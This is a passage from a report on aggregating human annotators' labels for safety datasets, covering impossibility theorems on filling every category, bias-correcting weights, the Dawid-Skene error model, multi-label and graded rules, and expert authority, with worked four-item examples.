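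The maximum-agreement rule therefore gives up only the per-item condition. The vote on whole lists by Cailloux and colleagues does the same, but it would be of little use for a large dataset. Two annotators who each label thousands of items will almost never submit identical lists, so each list would have one supporter and the tie-break would choose the winner. The maximum-agreement rule would still count every vote on every item.

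A full category may still contain the wrong items. If all annotators label everything as violence, the rule must put some item in fraud even though no one voted for it. A team could require at least 50 items per category by changing one number in the flow problem. But if a batch contains only five cases of self-harm, the rule will fill the other 45 places with whatever items lose the fewest votes by moving there.

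### Ties that the votes cannot break

The tie in the four-item example is not a coincidence. In *Anonymous and neutral classification aggregation*, Cailloux and colleagues ask whether a rule can fill every category while treating all annotators equally and all items equally. Equal treatment of annotators means the result stays the same if they exchange their lists. Equal treatment of items means that if the items change places in every list, their pooled labels move with them. An item's pooled label may depend on the labels annotators give to other items.

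Their proof uses lists that go round in a circle. With three annotators and four items, they could be these:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | V | S | F | F |
| Annotator 2 | S | F | V | F |
| Annotator 3 | F | V | S | F |

If annotator 1 takes over annotator 2's list, annotator 2 takes annotator 3's and annotator 3 takes annotator 1's, the pooled labels must stay the same. This exchange has the same effect on the table as moving item 2's column to item 1, item 3's to item 2 and item 1's to item 3, so the pooled labels of these items must move in the same way. They can do this and stay the same only if all three labels are equal. Items 1 to 3 therefore share one category. Item 4 can add at most one more, so at least one of the three categories is empty.

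The general theorem applies when there are at least three categories, more items than categories, and a number of annotators that has a divisor between 2 and *m*, the number of items. Under these conditions, no rule that fills every category treats all annotators alike and all items alike. Every number divides itself, so the theorem covers any panel of two or more annotators that is no larger than the batch, which in practice includes almost any safety dataset.

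In the table above, 12 complete labellings tie under the maximum-agreement rule (this report's own count). Each labels item 4 as F, which matches three votes, and matches one vote on each of the other items. There are 27 ways to label the first three items, and 12 of them include both V and S, which is needed to fill every category. Nothing in the votes favours one of the 12 over the others.

A similar theorem covers categories. If the number of annotators has a divisor between 2 and *n* − 1, no rule that fills every category treats all annotators equally and all categories equally. Suppose one annotator labels four items V, S, F, F and the other labels them S, V, F, F. Swapping the annotators has the same effect as swapping the names V and S, so the pooled list must stay the same when those names are swapped, which means it cannot contain V or S.

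Equal treatment is possible for some unusual batches. For five annotators, four items and two categories, Cailloux and colleagues repair majority voting by hand. Suppose the majority leaves self-harm empty. Each item then has at most two votes for self-harm, so there are at most eight in all, and each annotator has cast between one and three of them. The repair depends on how these votes are distributed:

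- If exactly one annotator used self-harm three times, that annotator's list wins. If nobody did, but exactly one annotator used it twice, that annotator's list wins.
- If three annotators used it twice and two used it once, the majority of the first three decides.
- In the remaining cases, every item with two votes for self-harm gets that label.

None of these steps depends on who the annotators are, which item comes first or which category is missing. But this batch has fewer items than annotators.

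For an ordinary dataset, something other than the votes must break some ties. A random draw gives every annotator and item the same chance, and the theorem does not exclude it because it covers only deterministic rules. A team can also use what it knows about the items. Endriss and Fernández see good reasons to treat items differently in annotation, for instance by giving them different default labels that only a clear majority can overturn. A safety team could break ties in favour of the item that an existing classifier rates most likely to be fraud.

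### What other items reveal about an annotator

Looking across items can be useful even when no category is at risk of being empty, because an annotator's other labels can reveal a bias. Endriss and Fernández reject the per-item condition for annotation for this reason. If someone labels nearly everything harmful, one more "harmful" label from that person is weak evidence.

They propose several ways to correct for this. In one of them, each vote for a label *X* by annotator *k* has the weight

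(share of *X* among all labels) / (share of *X* among annotator *k*'s labels).

Suppose half of all labels in a project are "harmful", but one annotator uses that label for only 20% of items. This annotator's "harmful" votes then have a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and their "safe" votes have a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. One "harmful" vote from this person outweighs two "safe" votes from annotators who use each label half the time, because those votes have a weight of 1 each.

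The weights treat annotators equally because they depend on the labels and not on annotators' names, but they do not guarantee that every category gets an item. In the four-item example, each annotator uses the labels in the same proportions as the whole group, so every weight is 1. The result is the majority's V, V, S, V, which leaves the fraud category empty.

Endriss and Fernández tested their methods on 800 pairs of texts, where the question was whether one text follows from the other. Each pair had labels from ten online workers, and the team compared the pooled labels with an expert standard:

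| Rule | Match with the expert labels |
|---|---|
| Majority, ties broken at random | 89.7% |
| Majority, ties count as "follows" | 87.5% |
| Majority, ties count as "does not follow" | 91.9% |
| Three bias-correcting rules | 90.8% to 91.5% |
| Consensus rule, up to 15 disagreements | 92.5% |
| Consensus rule, no disagreements | 86.6% |

The consensus rule first labels the item with the strongest majority, drops any annotator who has disagreed with too many of the labels settled so far, and continues with the remaining annotators. With up to 15 disagreements allowed, it kept 156 of the 164 annotators.

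The gains from correcting bias are small and may come mostly from the ties. The workers split five to five on 65 of the 800 pairs. They said "follows" 57% of the time, although it was correct for exactly half the pairs, so counting every tie as "does not follow" did better than all three bias-correcting rules. But a team without the expert labels could not have known that this would do better, and the bias-correcting rules never produced a tie.

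### Estimating each annotator's errors

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more detailed way to use an annotator's other labels. Their model assumes that every item has a true category and that, given that category, annotators err independently. The model's unknowns are shares and error rates. The share *s<sub>j</sub>* is the proportion of items that truly belong to category *j*. The error rate θ<sub>*k*</sub>(*l* | *j*) is the probability that annotator *k* gives the label *l* to an item whose true category is *j*.

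Nobody knows the true categories, so the method estimates them and the error rates in turn:

1. Start with the vote shares. For item 1 in the example, the probability of violence is 2/3 and that of fraud is 1/3.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractions of items, and use them to estimate the shares and every annotator's error rates.
3. Calculate new probabilities for each item. The probability of category *j* is proportional to *s<sub>j</sub>* multiplied by θ<sub>*k*</sub>(*l* | *j*) for every annotator *k*, where *l* is the label that *k* gave the item.
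4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle, and give each item its most probable category.

Here is the first round for item 1, which annotator 1 labelled F and the other two labelled V (this calculation and those that follow are original). The starting probabilities make violence half of all items and fraud a quarter. They imply that annotator 1 calls a case of violence fraud one time in three, and that each of the others labels violence correctly two times in three. For fraud, annotator 1 is right one time in three, annotator 2 says V one time in three and annotator 3 says V two times in three. The two products are

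violence: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 2/27

fraud: 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/54.

The probability of fraud therefore falls from 1/3 to 1/5. By symmetry, the same happens on item 2. On item 3, it falls to 1/9. Further rounds give a surprising result:

| Round | Probability that item 1 is fraud |
|---|---|
| Start | 33% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 12 | 52% |
| 18 | 99% |

The method's final labels are F, F, S, V. It overrules the majority on items 1 and 2 because it estimates that annotator 3 always labels fraud as violence and that annotators 1 and 2 each recognise fraud half the time. This labelling matches only 6 of the individual labels.

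The method fills every category in this case only by luck. It estimates 20 free numbers from 12 labels, so the result depends on the starting point. If the first step uses the majority labels instead of the vote shares, the estimated share of fraud is zero. Every product for fraud is then zero, so fraud stays empty in every later round. Thousands of items make the estimates much steadier, but the four steps still don't guarantee that each category will be the most probable one for some item. Shared errors can also distort the estimates.

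A team could get both benefits by putting the estimated probabilities into the flow problem. If each link is worth the logarithm of the probability instead of the number of votes, the best flow is the most probable labelling that fills every category.

The model assumes there is a true category to find. Endriss and Fernández doubt this for tasks about language, and treat pooled labels as a record of a community's views. On that view, an annotator with an unusual idea of fraud is not necessarily making errors, so there is less reason to give that person's votes a different weight.

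### Several labels per item

Item 1 in the four-item example, the demand for money backed by a threat, could reasonably count as both fraud and violence. Fioravanti and colleagues study pooling rules that may put an item in several categories, while each annotator still chooses one category per item and uses every category. The pooled result must give every item at least one category and every category at least one item.

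These rules still satisfy the per-item condition, along with two others. Supportiveness requires that at least one annotator gave the item each label it receives in the pooled result. Responsibility requires that, for every pooled label, at least one annotator who gave it could have secured it alone, whatever the others said.

Supportiveness replaces unanimity, which is too weak here because it would let a rule put an item in every category whenever two annotators disagree. The annotators in the example disagree on all four items, so each item would count as violence, self-harm and fraud. No category would be empty, but the labels would be useless.

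Fioravanti and colleagues prove that the rules meeting all these conditions have one form. For each item and category, there is a fixed group of annotators, and the item enters the category exactly when at least one member of the group puts it there. The groups can differ, but they must overlap in two ways:

- For each item, at least one annotator must belong to the groups for all categories. Whatever this person calls the item then counts, so the item cannot end up without a label.
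- For each category, at least one annotator must belong to the groups for all items. This person uses the category somewhere, so it cannot be empty.

The table shows the results for the example with three different groups, each used for every item and category:

| Group | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | F | V | S | V |
| Annotators 1 and 2 | F, V | V, F | S | V |
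| All three | F, V | V, F | S, F | V, S |

If a group has only one member, that member is a dictator. In a larger group, any member can add labels, but nobody can remove them. If the rule must treat all annotators equally, every group includes everyone, and the rule accepts every label that anyone proposes.

Accepting a label from any one annotator lets in many false positives when the harm is rare. In the earlier model with 5,000 items, this rule brought in about 148 wrong items for self-harm with three annotators, and it would bring in about 480 with ten such annotators. Adding annotators makes this rule worse, though it usually makes a vote more accurate.

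A quota rule that requires two supporters for a label instead of one violates responsibility, because neither supporter could secure the label alone. But it treats annotators equally, and Fioravanti and colleagues give an example of such a rule, with two annotators, that fills every category. Their rule requires two supporters for three combinations of item and category, and one supporter for all the others.

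Quotas cannot go much further than this, as an original calculation shows. Suppose item *i* needs *q<sub>i</sub>* supporters to count as fraud. Each of the *p* annotators uses fraud at least once, so there are at least *p* fraud labels. Fraud is empty only if every item has at most *q<sub>i</sub>* − 1 of them. This can never happen if

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*q<sub>i</sub>* − 1) < *p*.

If the sum is *p* or more, the annotators can spread their fraud labels so that no item reaches its quota. With three annotators, therefore, at most two items can need more than one vote to count as fraud. In a batch of 10,000 items, at least 9,998 would each count as fraud on a single vote.

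The dictatorship theorem also applies to the whole procedure if the team uses one of these rules first and then picks one accepted label per item, with a per-item rule that respects unanimity and fills every category.

### Graded labels

Fioravanti (2024), in *Fuzzy Classification Aggregation*, lets items belong to categories by degrees. An annotator might call an item 70% fraud and 30% violence. An item's degrees add up to 1, and a category counts as filled if its degrees over all items add up to at least 1. With at least three items, and at least as many items as categories, four conditions allow only weighted averages of the annotators' degrees:

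- Independence is the per-item condition, applied to degrees.
- Zero unanimity means that if every annotator gives an item a degree of 0 in some category, so does the pooled result.
- Optimality means that if all annotators' degrees for a category add up to the same total over the batch, the pooled degrees add up to that total too.
- Non-dictatorship excludes an average in which one annotator has all the weight.

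If the rule must also treat annotators equally, only the plain average remains.

Averages fill every category. If each annotator's degrees for fraud add up to at least 1, so does any weighted average of them. Fioravanti shows that no other rule qualifies, using a 1984 theorem by Aczél, Ng and Wagner. If a separate function pools the degrees for each item, the pooled degrees add up to 1 whenever every annotator's degrees do, and zero unanimity holds, then all the functions must be the same weighted average. Finally, each annotator must have the same weight in every category, since an item's pooled degrees must add up to 1. Meng (2025) extends the result to a continuum of annotators in *Continuous Classification Aggregation*, so even an unlimited panel would have to use averages.

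In the four-item example, every annotator labels exactly one item as fraud. The plain average gives items 1, 2 and 3 a fraud degree of 1/3 each. These degrees add up to 1, as optimality requires, so fraud is filled in Fioravanti's sense. If the team then assigns each item the category with its largest degree, it gets V, V, S, V again, with no item labelled fraud.

Optimality is also a substantial condition. If all annotators find exactly one case of fraud because they make the same mistake, the pooled degrees must still add up to exactly one.

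The answer depends on how a filled category is defined. Alcantud, Díaz and Montes had earlier required every category to contain an item with a degree above 0.5. Fioravanti explains that this requirement brings back a kind of dictator. Whenever that annotator gives an item a degree above 0.5 in a category, the pooled degree is also above 0.5.

Whether vague labels are a problem depends on their use. A classifier can learn from shares directly, as the Bielik Guard classifiers do. A benchmark that counts right and wrong answers usually needs a definite label for each item, and so does a test set with a fixed number of examples per harm.

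### Limits on which categories an item may enter

A team might also rule out some labels in advance. In an example from *Disagreement and Language* (Craven, 2026), people disagree about whether Handel's *Semele* is an opera or an oratorio, but no dictionary definition would allow anyone to call it jazz. A written safety policy can limit disagreement in the same way, for example by ruling out the label "weapons" for a request that mentions none.

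Craven (2023), in *Domain Restrictions in the Aggregation of Classifications*, finds very little scope for such limits in Maniquet and Mongin's setting. Craven therefore develops a hybrid setting, which combines conditions on single items with conditions on pairs of items. In that setting, a majority-based rule works if and only if no item is eligible for more than two categories.

Ordinary majority voting can leave a category empty even when each item has only two eligible categories. In the four-item example, no item received more than two different labels, yet majority voting assigned no item to fraud.

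Stricter limits on which categories each item can belong to can allow a rule to fill every category without a dictator. Suppose items 1 and 2 can only be violence or self-harm, and no other item can be either. Majority voting by an odd number of annotators then always fills both categories, as it does with two items and two categories. But a real batch would rarely divide this way.

### Dividing authority among experts

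A team might want several experts with authority over different parts of the data instead of one dictator. Fioravanti (2024) examines this idea in *Expert Classification Aggregation* for rules that give each item one label and never leave a category empty.

Giving experts authority over items conflicts with unanimity. An earlier example showed that a per-item rule can fail if annotator 1 decides item 1 and annotator 2 decides item 2. Fioravanti proves that the conflict remains even if the rule can use labels from other items and the experts have much less authority. For example, no rule can respect unanimity while letting annotator 1 decide only whether item 1 is violence and annotator 2 decide only whether item 2 is self-harm.

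Fioravanti suggests that a weaker power would be compatible with unanimity, namely that an expert can put an item in a category but cannot keep it out. This works if there are as many items as categories. With more items and at least three categories, it can fail, as an original example shows. Annotator 1 has the power to put item 1 in violence, annotator 2 has the power to put item 2 in self-harm, and any other annotators hand in the same list as annotator 1:

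| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | V | F | V | S |
| Annotator 2 | F | S | V | S |
| Pooled | V | S | V | S |

The experts' powers determine items 1 and 2, unanimity determines items 3 and 4, and fraud is empty.

If the team gives up unanimity, a per-item rule can let experts decide items, provided that there are at least two more items than categories. This rule fixes one item in each category, much like a planted example, and leaves the others to the experts. With enough items, every annotator can decide at least one. If an item's label can also depend on how annotators labelled other items, one more item than there are categories is enough. The rule then gives the experts' two items the labels they chose and labels the others so that no category is empty.

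No rule that fills every category can give two experts authority over their own categories, even without any other conditions. Such authority might seem more natural for safety data, where a specialist in child protection could decide what counts as child abuse and a specialist in financial crime could decide what counts as fraud. Fioravanti defines it as a rule under which an item can enter a category only if that category's expert puts it there. If the violence expert labels only item 1 as violence, and the self-harm expert labels only item 1 as self-harm, then item 1 is the only item that can fill either category, and it cannot fill both.

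Allowing several labels per item removes this conflict, because item 1 can then have both. In the terms of Fioravanti and colleagues, each expert is a group of one for a single category. Every category contains at least one item as long as its expert uses it at least once. But an item can end up without any label, for example if the violence expert calls it self-harm and the self-harm expert calls it violence. To prevent this, the team could add a generalist to every group, whose labels would always count. It could also discard the unlabelled items if it doesn't need them, which would not empty any category.
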